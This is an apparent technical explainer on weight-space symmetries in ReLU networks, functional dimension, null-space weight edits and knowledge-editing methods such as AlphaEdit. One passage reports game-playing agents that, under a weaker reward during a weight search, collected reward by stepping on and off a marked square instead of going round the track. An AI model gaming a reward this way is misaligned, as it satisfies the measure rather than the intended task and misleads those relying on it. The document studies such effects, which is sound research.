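- A unit may be off for every input. ReLU activations are never negative, so a second-layer unit ReLU(−h₁ − h₂ − 1) always outputs 0. Small changes to its incoming weights have no effect, and neither does any change to its outgoing weights.
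- Two units in consecutive layers may never be on together. Let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and consider the unit ReLU(h₂ − v·h₁ − 1). When x is positive, h₂ is 0 and the unit is off for every v ≥ 0. When x is negative, h₁ is 0 and v multiplies nothing. The unit computes ReLU(−x − 1) whatever non-negative value v has.
- A later ReLU may erase something that an earlier layer computed. ReLU(ReLU(x + b) − b − 2) equals ReLU(x − 2) for every b > −2, because the outer unit is off wherever the inner one bends.
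- All the activations of a layer may lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. The next layer's weights then matter only along that subspace.

The same paper's main theorem states that if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, a set of weight settings with positive volume has no hidden symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar found an apparent gap in the construction behind the theorem, because a later layer can be inactive near a crossing, so that the crossing does not affect the output. They built a different construction that avoids this problem.

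### What the 2026 theorem proves

Grillo and Montúfar prove that if a fully connected ReLU architecture has at least two units in its input layer and in every hidden layer, its weight space contains a nonempty open set of identifiable settings. Because the set is open, a setting in it stays in it after any small enough change to all the weights at once, so the set has positive volume. These settings are identifiable among all weight settings of the architecture, including the non-generic ones.

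The proof has three steps:

1. Build a network layer by layer so that boundaries in adjacent layers cross and every layer has at least one active unit on the region in question. No crossing is then hidden, and small changes to the weights preserve these properties.
2. Show that the pattern of bends determines the weights among all generic settings. This includes the signs in the last hidden layer, because generic weights do not cancel.
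3. Remove the networks that share their function with a non-generic setting. Non-generic settings have a lower dimension than the whole weight space, so the functions they compute do too, and removing them leaves a smaller open set.

"Most" in the paper's title refers to architectures. The theorem does not show that most weight settings of an architecture are identifiable, and the volume of the identifiable set is unknown. The results also leave open what happens when a layer before the output has only one unit.

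Grillo and Montúfar proved that hidden symmetries can arise without superfluous units, unlike in tanh networks. If a network has at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer, and at least four units in the last hidden layer, there is also an open set of settings that each have a continuous family of equivalents, even though no network with fewer hidden units in some layer computes the same function.

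The construction uses two units in the last hidden layer that are always on, k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ + 1) and k₂ = ReLU(2h₁ + h₂ + 1), where h₁ and h₂ are nonnegative activations of the previous layer. Both sums are positive for every input, so the two ReLUs do nothing, and any invertible 2 × 2 matrix close to the identity can mix the units. For instance, k₁′ = k₁ + 0.5k₂ = ReLU(2h₁ + 2.5h₂ + 1.5) can replace k₁. If the two outputs were 2k₁ + 3k₂ and k₁ − k₂, they are now 2k₁′ + 2k₂ and k₁′ − 1.5k₂. A 2 × 2 matrix has four free numbers and rescaling accounts for two of them, which leaves two hidden directions.

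If at least one of two ReLU networks is identifiable, a difference between their parameters that the known symmetries don't explain therefore proves that they compute different functions. Having no redundant units isn't enough to make a network identifiable. The theorem also doesn't cover transformers, where the unexplained differences of most practical interest would occur.

### Functional dimension

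Numerical methods can find continuous families of equivalent weights without analysing bends. For a fixed batch of inputs, the Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, with one row for each output number on each input and one column for each weight. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) defines the batch functional dimension as the rank of this matrix, which is the number of independent weight directions that change the output on the batch to first order. The functional dimension is the largest such rank over all finite batches. Both definitions require inputs at which the derivatives exist.

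The function a·ReLU(wx + b) has three weights. Where the unit is on, the derivatives with respect to a, w and b are wx + b, ax and a. Where it is off, they are all zero. For 3·ReLU(2x − 1), which switches on at x = ½, different batches give:

| Batch | Nonzero rows of the Jacobian | Rank | Directions that look free |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 and 0.25 | none | 0 | 3 |
| x = 0 and 1 | (1, 3, 3) | 1 | 2 |
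| x = 1 and 2 | (1, 3, 3), (3, 6, 3) | 2 | 1 |
| x = 1, 2 and 3 | (1, 3, 3), (3, 6, 3), (5, 9, 3) | 2 | 1 |

The third point doesn't raise the rank, because its row (5, 9, 3) is twice (3, 6, 3) minus (1, 3, 3). In general, every nonzero row is x·(w, a, 0) + (b, 0, a), a combination of two fixed vectors, so the rank can't exceed 2, and the functional dimension is 2. The remaining direction, (−3, 2, −1), is tangent to the rescaling curve.

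If only one input in the batch activates the neuron, a weight change can alter the function without changing any output on the batch. For example, adding 1 to w and subtracting 1 from b turns 3·ReLU(2x − 1) into 3·ReLU(3x − 2). Both functions output 0 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1, but at x = 2 the output rises from 9 to 12. If no input in the batch activates the neuron, small changes to any of its three weights leave the batch outputs unchanged.

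A low rank may therefore come from a poor batch or from spare directions in the network. A small batch always gives a low rank, because the rank cannot exceed the number of inputs times the number of outputs. Adding inputs can raise the rank only if they bring out behaviour that the batch does not already cover. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues showed that, for most weight settings of a network with n-dimensional input, n + 1 suitably placed points inside one linear region give all the rank that region can contribute.

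Each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the function, so the functional dimension is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. The theorem of Grillo and Montúfar implies that some weight settings reach this limit in every architecture it covers. For a network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and twelve weights, the limit is 10. Other settings of the same architecture can be far below the limit. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues give an example with seven weights, one input and two hidden units, in which the output also passes through a ReLU. With one choice of signs, the function has two bends, two slopes and a constant level that vary independently, so the functional dimension is 5. With another choice, such as ReLU(−ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(x − 1) − 1), which equals ReLU(x − 2), only one bend and one slope can vary. The functional dimension is then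 2, and the weights can change in five independent directions without changing the function.

To see how common such losses are, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick estimated the functional dimension of 5,000 randomly initialised networks for each of several architectures. They used 100 times as many random inputs as the maximum possible dimension. Among networks with four layers of weights, 25, 48 and 66 per cent reached the maximum when the input and all hidden layers had width 5, 10 and 15 respectively. With six layers of weights, only 1, 3 and 5 per cent did. These percentages may be slightly too low, because the only error a finite batch of inputs can introduce is to underestimate the dimension.

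Even the maximum rank rules out only extra continuous families of equivalent weights. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with its output bias, has seven weights and two hidden units. Its functional dimension is 5, the highest possible for a network of that size, but the separate sign-flipped network given at the start still computes the same function.

The gap between the rank on a batch and the maximum rank over all inputs also appears in trained networks. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, trained networks on images of handwritten digits. The rank on the training images fell during training, while the maximum over all inputs stayed close to the number of weights. Most of the directions in weight space that seemed to leave the output on the images unchanged would therefore have changed the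 output on some other input.

### Activations that no input can produce

Null-space edits can also be exact. Such an edit adds a matrix Δ to a weight matrix W, where Δh = 0 for every recorded activation h. The edit is an exact equivalence if Δh = 0 for every activation h that any input can produce.

Recorded activations alone do not show whether a weight change preserves a network's function on every input or only on the training data. For example, if one network has hidden activations (ReLU(x), ReLU(2x)) and another has (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)), recording both on positive x only gives (x, 2x) and (x, 0), so each set lies on a line. The first network's activations stay on its line for every x, so adding t·(2, −1) to a row of the next weight matrix contributes t·(2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x)), which is always zero. The second network's activations leave its line when x is negative, so adding t·(0, 1) contributes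 t·ReLU(−x), which is zero on the recorded data but 3t at x = −3.

In both networks the incoming weight matrix has rank 1, so low rank before a ReLU does not guarantee that the activations lie in a low-dimensional subspace. It does if the low-rank matrix A feeds into the next matrix W with no nonlinearity in between. Any Δ with ΔA = 0 then leaves the product unchanged, since (W + Δ)A = WA. If the activations all lie in a shifted subspace, an edit orthogonal to its directions adds the same constant for every input, and the next bias can subtract it. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick also proved a version for single ReLU units that, under some geometric conditions, requires only the activations that switch the unit on to lie in such a subspace.

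In transformers, LayerNorm allows an exact edit of this kind. It subtracts the mean, so the vector's entries sum to zero before the learned gains and biases are applied. Adding a constant t to every entry of a row in the next matrix therefore changes that row's output by t times this sum, which is zero. For example, centring (5, 3, 1) gives (2, 0, −2), and the rows (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) both map this to −4. LayerNorm also divides by the standard deviation, which scales both results equally.

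Learned gains change which edit to the weights leaves the result unchanged. With gains 1, 2 and 4, the centred vector (3, −1, −2) becomes (3, −2, −8), whose entries sum to −7. Adding t to every weight would change the result by −7t, but adding t, t/2 and t/4 changes it by 3t − t − 2t = 0. In general, the edit adds t divided by the entry's gain to each weight, provided that no gain is zero. The learned biases contribute only a constant, which the next layer's bias can absorb.

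Every row that multiplies a LayerNorm output has one such free direction. Each block of GPT-2 Small has 5,376 of these rows, with 3 × 768 in the query, key and value matrices and 3,072 in the hidden units. No batch of text can raise the rank of the Jacobian along these directions. RMSNorm creates no such direction, because it fixes a vector's length without removing its mean. Vectors of a fixed length form a sphere, which does not fit inside any lower-dimensional subspace.

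## Weight changes that preserve the output only on observed data

The LayerNorm edit is exact because no input can give the activations a component along the edited direction. More often, the recorded activations have no component along a direction but other inputs could produce one, so editing the weights along that direction preserves the output only on the recorded data.

### Null-space edits

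Suppose that an engineer runs a dataset through a network and records the activations h₁, …, hₙ that enter a layer with weight matrix W. Let Δ be any matrix of the same shape with Δhᵢ = 0 for every recorded activation. Then

(W + Δ)hᵢ = Whᵢ + Δhᵢ = Whᵢ.

Every later layer receives the same vectors as before, so the network's output on the dataset stays the same. *KUDA* (2026), a method for making language models forget selected knowledge, proves this for weight updates meant to leave earlier tasks unaffected. The argument holds for Δ of any size. On any other activation h, the layer's output shifts by Δh. This shift is zero if h is a linear combination of recorded activations; otherwise, some choice of Δ makes it arbitrarily large.

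For example, let the recorded activations be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and let one row of W be (2, −1, 0). The row's outputs on the two activations are 2 and −1. The direction (1, 1, −1) is orthogonal to both activations, and so are its multiples, but no other directions are. Adding ten times this direction to the row gives (12, 9, −10), with these results:

| Activation | Original row | Edited row |
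|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1), recorded | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 1), recorded | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 2), the sum of the two | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1.01), slightly noisy | 2 | 1.9 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 21 |

If a layer has d inputs and the recorded activations span r dimensions, each row of its weight matrix has d − r free directions. A layer with m outputs has m rows, so it has m(d − r) free directions in total. For example, a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, as in GPT-2 Small, has 68 × 3,072 = 208,896 free directions if the recorded activations span 700 dimensions.

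Biases can add to the number of free directions. A bias acts like a weight on an extra input that is always 1, so the two recorded activations become (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1), which leave two of the four dimensions unused. One new free direction is to add t to the third weight and subtract t from the bias. These changes cancel on both recorded activations because their third entry is 1. On (1, 1, 0), where the third entry is 0, the output falls by t.

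The free directions depend on the dataset. If the engineer had recorded only (1, 0, 1), the row would have two independent free directions instead of one. Adding (1, 1, 0) to the original pair would leave none, while adding (1, 1, 2) would make no difference. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses this dependence to break a network into parts. If one direction in weight space stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should not change the output on inputs where the network doesn't use that fact. The method looks for a set of such directions, only a few of which matter on any one input. It recovered the known parts of three toy models with small errors.

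Null-space edits also fit Zhao and colleagues' definition of a data-dependent symmetry, which requires that one can combine and undo the changes belonging to each batch of data. A null-space edit replaces the weight matrix W with W + MP, where M is any matrix and P projects onto the directions orthogonal to all of the batch's activations. Editing with M and then M′ gives the same weights as editing with M + M′, and editing with −M undoes the edit with M.

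### Directions with little variation

Bushnaq and colleagues note that in real networks, recorded activations always vary at least a little in every direction. The matrix G = (1/n) · Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ measures this variation. Adding a vector v to a row of W changes that row's output on the i-th activation by v·hᵢ, so the mean squared change is vᵀGv. If v is t times a unit eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, this equals t²λ.

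A direction with λ = 0 therefore allows weight changes of any size, and one with a small λ allows large changes. If the mean squared change in the output is limited to ε, t can be as large as √(ε/λ). With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.000001, t can reach 100. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest treating a direction as effectively free when λ is below ε, which means that t can exceed 1.

A rank calculation reveals little here, as adding the noisy activation (1, 0, 1.01) to the two recorded ones shows. The three activations span all three dimensions, so the row has no exact null direction. But adding t·(1, 1, −1) to the row still doesn't change the first two outputs, and it changes the third by −0.01t. The mean squared change is 0.0001t²/3, which stays below 0.01 for any t up to about 17.3. With t = 17, the output on (1, 1, 0) rises from 1 to 35.

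*BARRIER* (2026), a method for erasing information from networks, bounds how far an edit can shift a layer's output on an arbitrary activation. One term of the bound is the error measured on the data, divided by the smallest singular value of the recorded activations and multiplied by the length of the new activation's component in the directions concerned. If the data hardly vary in some direction, that singular value is small, so the bound can be large even when the measured error is small. The bound also covers only one layer's output, and later layers can enlarge the change.

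### Gradients that do not span a layer

Later layers may ignore some changes in a layer's output. Let p = Wh be the vector that a layer computes before its nonlinear function, and let f be the network's output. The derivative of f with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ is

∂f/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂f/∂pᵢ) · hⱼ.

Null-space edits use directions missing from the activations h. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that directions missing from the gradients ∂f/∂p also create freedom.

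For example, take a layer with the rows (2, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), followed by the output ReLU(p₁ + 3) + ReLU(p₂ + 3). On the recorded activations (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the pair (p₁, p₂) is (2, 1) and (−1, 2). Both ReLUs are on for both inputs, so the gradient of the output with respect to (p₁, p₂) is always (1, 1), and the gradients don't span the direction (1, −1). Adding any vector to the first row and subtracting it from the second leaves p₁ + p₂ unchanged. With the vector (1, 0, 0), the rows become (3, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 1), and the outputs on the data are still 9 and 7. On the activation (4, 0, 0), the edit switches off the second ReLU, and the output changes from 14 to 15. Too large a change would also switch off a ReLU on the recorded data, so these edits are limited in size, unlike null-space edits.

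Each missing gradient direction gives one free direction for every input coordinate of the layer, or three in this example. Null-space edits give two, one for each row. One edit, adding (1, 1, −1) to the first row and subtracting it from the second, belongs to both groups, so the six weights have 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 free directions. The remaining two directions correspond to the two recorded inputs.

When the gradient is zero in some direction, only very small changes in that direction are guaranteed to leave the output nearly unchanged. Suppose the output is p₁ + p₂² and p₂ is 0 on all the data. The gradient is then (1, 0), so p₂ appears not to matter. But shifting p₂ by t changes the output by t² and produces a behavioural loss of t⁴. Null-space edits of any size, by contrast, leave the layer's output on the data unchanged.

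To compare such cases, Bushnaq and colleagues define an effective parameter count based on the volume of weight space in which the behavioural loss is below ε. If this volume is proportional to a power of ε, the count is twice the exponent. If changing a single weight by t adds t² to the loss, the allowed range has a width proportional to ε^(1/2), so the weight counts as one parameter. If the change adds t⁴, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), and the weight counts as half a parameter. A weight that does not affect the loss counts as zero.

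### ReLU units that switch together

Bushnaq and colleagues call two ReLU units synchronised if they are on for exactly the same inputs in the dataset. One can then mix the units before the ReLU and undo the mixing afterwards.

For example, suppose a network adds the outputs of two ReLU units with weight rows (2, −1, 0) and (1, −2, 0). On the activation (1, 0, 1), the rows give 2 and 1, so both units are on and the network outputs 3. On (0, 1, 1), they give −1 and −2, so both units are off and the network outputs 0. Replacing the first row with the sum of the two, (3, −3, 0), and setting the second unit's outgoing weight to zero preserves both outputs. On (1, 1, 0), the original rows give 1 and −1, so only the first unit is on, and the original network outputs 1 while the new one outputs 0.

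In general, one can multiply the incoming weights of a synchronised block by any invertible matrix C with no negative entries, and multiply the outgoing weights by C⁻¹. The signs of the units' inputs don't change, so each unit is active on the same observed inputs as before. A block of s units has up to s² free directions, of which s are the ordinary rescalings that work on every input. Two synchronised units therefore have up to two extra directions. Some of these may coincide with null-space edits, so adding the totals could count some directions twice.

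If the two units disagree on a few inputs in the dataset, mixing them may still cause little behavioural loss, since the loss is an average. But the output on those inputs can change considerably.

Attention heads allow similar changes. If two heads in a layer have the same attention weights throughout the data, mixing their value vectors and adjusting their output matrices to compensate preserves the layer's output on that data. For two heads of width 64, as in GPT-2 Small, this gives up to 2 × 64² = 8,192 extra directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output on the data.

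The weights of a unit that is off on all the data can vary even more freely. The row (1, 1, −2) gives −1 on both recorded activations, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so the ReLU outputs 0 and the outgoing weight can have any value. On (1, 1, 0), which is not in the data, the row gives 2, so an outgoing weight of 1,000 adds 2,000 to the next layer's sum. The incoming weights can also change, as long as the unit stays off on the data. For example, (3, 1, −4) gives −1 and −3 on the recorded activations and 4 on (1, 1, 0). In the terms used above, the unit's activation and the gradient through it are both missing from the data.

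### Behaviour manifolds

Geometrically, the rows (w₁, w₂, w₃) that output 2 on (1, 0, 1) form the plane w₁ + w₃ = 2, and those that output −1 on (0, 1, 1) form the plane w₂ + w₃ = −1. The planes meet in the line (2, −1, 0) + t(1, 1, −1), which contains every row that a null-space edit can produce.

*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) extends this picture to whole networks. A behaviour manifold is a set of weight settings that all give the same outputs on the training inputs. Suppose a network has N weights, one output number and k training inputs, with k smaller than N. Each input usually removes one dimension, so the manifold usually has N − k dimensions. This matches the layer with six weights and two recorded inputs, which has 6 − 2 = 4 free directions.

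The manifold can have more than N − k dimensions if the inputs impose overlapping constraints. For each input, Hebbar calls the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights a behavioural gradient. The number of linearly independent behavioural gradients is the batch functional dimension from the previous section, and the manifold's dimension is at most N minus this number. It can therefore exceed N − k only if the gradients are linearly dependent. Hebbar argues that this usually happens when a network discards information. For example, if an intermediate layer gives several inputs the same activation, their gradients with respect to all later weights are identical.

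Language models have so many training examples that N − k is often negative. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model, for instance, was trained on far more tokens than it has weights. Counting weights and examples then doesn't guarantee any freedom to change the weights while preserving the output on the training data. Any such freedom must come from overlap between the constraints, which can arise when activations miss some directions or units are synchronised.

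Hebbar also connected behaviour manifolds to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The loss is flat to second order in any direction where the Hessian is zero, and some researchers think training tends to find flat regions. Hebbar claimed that at a local minimum of the training loss, the Hessian's rank equals the number of independent behavioural gradients. In a comment on Hebbar's post, Spencer Becker-Kahn objected that behaviour can change while the loss stays constant, so the connection needs a more careful argument.

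The claim can fail, for example in a network with a single weight θ and output θ². If the desired output is −1, the loss is (θ² + 1)², which has its minimum at θ = 0. The behavioural gradient, 2θ, is zero there and so has rank 0, but the second derivative of the loss is 4, so the Hessian has rank 1. Hebbar replied that the claim holds for squared error and some other losses when the network fits every target perfectly.

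The behavioural loss avoids this problem because its targets are the network's own outputs, which the network always fits. Even then, a zero in the Hessian does not guarantee a free direction. If the desired output in the example is 0, the loss is θ⁴. Only θ = 0 gives that output, so the behaviour manifold is a single point even though both ranks are 0.

Becker-Kahn also pointed out that Hebbar's main result is a standard theorem about smooth functions, and doubted that such general facts could reveal much about deep learning. Hebbar agreed that the theorem was standard and said the aim was to study cases where the gradients are dependent. In Hebbar's first experiments, on networks with about 20 weights and four examples, the dimension of the manifold did not seem to predict which solution training would find. These criticisms do not apply to null-space edits, because the proof for those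 edits uses neither the Hessian nor any assumption about training.

### Following flat directions

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, turned approximately flat directions into a search method. They start from a trained network and measure half the behavioural loss on a fixed set of inputs, called the probe set. The method then repeats these steps:

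1. Find directions in which the Hessian of this loss is close to zero, and take a small step along them.
2. Take a few steps of gradient descent on the loss to bring the outputs back towards those of the original network.
3. If the loss is still above a threshold, recalculate the flat directions at the current weights.

The corrections are necessary because a step along a direction with zero curvature can still change the output, as in the example with p₂², and because the flat directions can rotate as the weights change.

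Huang and colleagues applied the method to an image classifier with 22 million weights, using 512 photographs as the probe set. They searched for weights that would represent the images differently inside the network but give the same output scores. The weights changed by only 1.3 per cent in norm, and the top-ranked label stayed the same on every probe image. Accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent on ImageNet, which was not used in the search. Yet the internal representations were less similar to the original ones, by the similarity measure used, than those of an untrained network were. The flat directions therefore also preserved much of the network's behaviour on new photographs, though only approximately.

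Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, showed clearer differences outside the test conditions. Their task was to remember three bits, and all the networks the search reached did so with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy. But one was less robust when Huang and colleagues disturbed its hidden activations, and another gradually lost the bits when it had to store them for longer than usual.

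In an experiment with game-playing agents, the search preserved only an estimate of the reward. Ten agents had learned to go round a track, but the reward in the search was for entering marked squares in the right direction, which an agent can also do by stepping on and off one square. Three of the ten searches ended with agents that did this and made no progress round the track. Equal reward is a much weaker condition than equal output, so this result provides little evidence about null-space edits.

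Huang and colleagues also measured how common nearly flat directions are in image classifiers of different sizes. They called a direction flat if a step of 1 per cent of the weight norm raised the loss by at most 0.05. The share of flat directions grew with network width and shrank with the number of image classes.

### Weight decay and unseen inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues consider the objection that such weights aren't free, because activations outside the training data may have components along the missing directions, and the weights on those directions can then affect the output. They reply that training often includes weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Weights on missing directions don't affect the training outputs, so nothing opposes the decay, and training tends to push them towards zero. The network then ignores any component a new input has along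 those directions.

In the earlier example, every row that gives the outputs 2 and −1 on the recorded activations has the form

(5/3, −4/3, 1/3) + c(1, 1, −1).

The original row has c = 1/3 and the edited row has c = 31/3. Decay pulls both towards the smallest-norm row, (5/3, −4/3, 1/3), which has c = 0. This would undo nearly all of the edit, but it would not recover the original function, because decay selects a different way of extending the recorded outputs to unseen activations. On (1, 1, 0), the smallest-norm row outputs 1/3, while the original row outputs 1.

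The 1/3 comes from splitting (1, 1, 0) into (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 2/3, −2/3). The first part is a third of the sum of the recorded activations, so its output is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The second part lies along the missing direction, and the smallest-norm row maps it to 0. Ignoring an unfamiliar component may be a sensible default, but we can't tell from the two recorded outputs whether 0 is correct.

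Without weight decay, ordinary gradient descent doesn't change a row's component along (1, 1, −1), because the gradient for each example is a multiple of that example's activation, which has no component in that direction. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call such directions a frozen subspace. In the linear networks they analyse, the initial weights in this subspace can affect performance on new inputs however long training lasts. Weights along directions with a small positive eigenvalue λ do change, but learning them takes time proportional to 1/λ. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes an algorithm that minimises the weight norm while fitting the data. In deep linear networks, the algorithm removed the components orthogonal to the training inputs, and with them the effect of the initial weights.

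How much weight decay removes depends on the training schedule. AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ now denotes the strength of the decay. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), language-model training typically uses λ = 0.1. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003, a weight changed only by decay shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 33,000 steps, so 5 per cent of the missing component remains after 100,000 steps. The edited row's output on (1, 1, 0) would fall from 21 to about 1.4. If the learning rate instead fell linearly to zero over those steps, as *Straight to Zero* recommends, 22 per cent would remain and the output would be about 4.9. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) likewise finds that the influence of the initial weights fades at a rate set by the learning rate and the decay.

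These figures describe the decay alone. AdamW's other updates can restore a component along a missing direction, or introduce one in a network that started with none. For example, starting from the row (0, 0, 0), gradient descent moves along (2, −1, 1), which is orthogonal to the missing direction (1, 1, −1). AdamW rescales each weight's step separately, so its first step is along (1, −1, 1), which has a component along that missing direction.

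Decay also weakens directions that the data do use, especially those with little variation. If gradient descent minimises the mean squared error plus μ times the squared norm of the row, the weight along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ settles at λ/(λ + μ) of the value that would fit the data best. For the two recorded activations, the eigenvalues are 1.5, 0.5 and 0. With μ = 0.01, the row keeps 99 and 98 per cent of its best-fit components along the first two eigenvectors, but it would keep only 9 per cent along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.001. If a few rare inputs depend on that direction, decay can suppress a response that training would otherwise have learned.

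The split between a weight and a bias is another arbitrary choice when the input never varies in training. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) analyses training on strings of bits in which one bit is constant. The weights on that bit have the same gradients as the biases, so the difference between them never changes under gradient descent. If such an input is always 1 and its weight and the bias must add up to 4, weight decay favours 2 for each, because equal parts have the smallest sum of squares. When the input is later 0, the two together contribute 2. A weight of 0 and a bias of 4 would fit the training data equally well but would still contribute 4.

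The weight decay reply applies only to the weights that training tends to produce. An engineer can add ten times the null direction to the row after training, and the row will stay at (12, 9, −10) unless someone trains the network further.

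## How well null-space edits preserve language models in practice

The main use of null-space edits in language models is knowledge editing, which changes a fact in a model's answers without retraining the model. If a country elects a new president, the edited model should give the new name however a user words the question, and its other answers should stay the same. An exact null-space edit helps keep them the same because it cannot change a layer's output on the recorded activations. But the methods used in practice only approximate a null space, which is partly why long series of edits have badly damaged some models in tests.

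### Origins in continual learning

Null-space editing comes from continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks one after another. Training on a new task tends to overwrite weights that the earlier tasks depend on. Gradient projection methods prevent this by removing the part of each weight update that would act on activations from earlier tasks. Adam-NSCL (Wang et al., 2021) projects updates onto an approximate null space of those activations. Other methods allow any update but penalize it. Elastic weight consolidation (2017) penalizes changes more heavily for weights to which the network's predictions are more sensitive. Researchers have since applied both approaches to knowledge editing.

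### AlphaEdit step by step

Many knowledge-editing methods change the matrix W that multiplies the hidden units' activations in a transformer block. They treat W as a lookup table. The hidden activation at the last token of a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", is a key k, and the product Wk is a value that carries information about the subject. (These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention heads.) MEMIT, a method from 2023, computes an update that gives the new keys their new values, with a penalty for changing the values of other keys, so it trades off success on the new facts against preservation of the old ones.

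Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced this penalty with a projection taken from Adam-NSCL. Their method works as follows:

1. Run about 100,000 facts from Wikipedia through the model and store their keys as the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which is the matrix G from the previous section times the number of keys. Eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are orthogonal to every sampled key.
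3. Discard the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.01. The remaining ones form the columns of a matrix U, and P = UUᵀ projects onto the space they span.
4. For each new fact, find its key and use gradient descent to find a value that makes the model give the new answer. These keys and values form the matrices K₁ and V₁.
5. Choose the Δ that minimises ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + ‖ΔP‖², and add ΔP to W. The first term fits the new facts, the second protects the keys Kₚ of earlier edits, and the third keeps the update small.

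If P removed every direction that the sampled keys use, PK₀ would be zero, and (W + ΔP)K₀ would equal WK₀. On this basis, Fang and colleagues state that the edited model's output stays the same when someone asks about the preserved knowledge.

For a first edit with a single key k₁, the solution is

ΔP = r(Pk₁)ᵀ / (1 + k₁ᵀPk₁),

where r is the target value minus the current one. For example, let K₀ consist of the earlier activations (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and let one row of W be (2, −1, 0). P then projects onto the direction (1, 1, −1). Suppose the new key is (1, 1, 0), on which the row outputs 1, and the target is 8. Then r = 7 and k₁ᵀPk₁ = 4/3, so the update is 2·(1, 1, −1) and the row becomes (4, 1, −2). It still outputs 2 and −1 on the sampled keys, and its output on the new key rises to 5. The penalty on the size of the update keeps it from reaching 8.

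Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on Llama3-8B by inserting 2,000 false facts from the CounterFact dataset in batches of 100. They measured efficacy, the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the original one. They also measured specificity, the share of prompts about related subjects for which the correct answer is still more probable than the inserted one. AlphaEdit reached an efficacy of 98.9 per cent and a specificity of 67.9 per cent, compared with 65.7 and 51.6 per cent for MEMIT. Scores on six general language tasks stayed close to their original levels through 3,000 edits. But specificity had been 89.5 per cent before editing, so the edits also affected many answers they were supposed to leave alone.

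### What the guarantee covers

K₀ is meant to represent everything the model should remember, but it contains only the keys of the sampled facts. CounterFact's specificity prompts are about subjects similar to the edited one, and the keys for those subjects may be missing from the sample. In the small example, the key (1, 0.9, 0) resembles the edited key, and the edit raises the row's output on it from 1.1 to 4.9. If K₀ holds one key per fact, it also omits the hidden activations of the other tokens in a prompt. *X-Edit* (2026), which applies the method to medical image models, likewise records the activation of only one summary token per image.

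A sample in one language may also give little protection to another. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* that Llama-3.1-8B's keys for English and for distant languages such as Hindi lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces. A projector built from English keys therefore leaves many of the directions Hindi keys use open to editing. English edits may still do little harm to Hindi, because each update depends on the English keys of the new facts. With AlphaEdit, the new answer became more probable than the original for 97 per cent of English edits, but for only 59 per cent when the prompts were in Hindi.

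The sampled keys are not fully protected either. Each block of Llama3-8B has 14,336 hidden units, and 100,000 keys can easily span all 14,336 dimensions. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) note in *BetaEdit* that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has full rank. No nonzero direction is then orthogonal to every key, so an exact null-space edit can't change anything. The threshold in step 3 avoids this by treating small eigenvalues as zero. *EvoEdit* (2025), a related method, uses a threshold for the same reason. Fang and colleagues mention their threshold in a footnote, but their proof assumes eigenvalues that are exactly zero.

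Adding the noisy key (1, 0, 1.01) to the two in the example raises the smallest eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ to only about 0.00002. This is far below 0.01, so AlphaEdit keeps the direction and makes almost the same update as before. The row's outputs on (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1.01) now shift by about 0.01, in opposite directions. One such error hardly matters, but a hundred similar edits could shift the outputs by about 1.

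### Leakage over thousands of edits

Liu and colleagues call this unintended change knowledge leakage and define it as ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, where Δ is the total update so far and V₀ = WK₀ contains the original values. This equals ‖ΔK₀‖, the square root of the summed squared changes in the layer's output on the sampled keys. It is closely related to the behavioural loss but measures the output of one layer instead of the whole network.

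The threshold and the size of the update together limit the leakage. Let uⱼ be the eigenvectors that AlphaEdit keeps, λⱼ their eigenvalues and τ the threshold. Then

‖ΔK₀‖² = Σⱼ λⱼ‖Δuⱼ‖² ≤ τ‖Δ‖².

With τ = 0.01, the leakage can be at most a tenth of the norm of the total update, so this limit is useful only if the update stays small. Successive edits may partly cancel, but if they point in similar directions, the total update grows with each edit.

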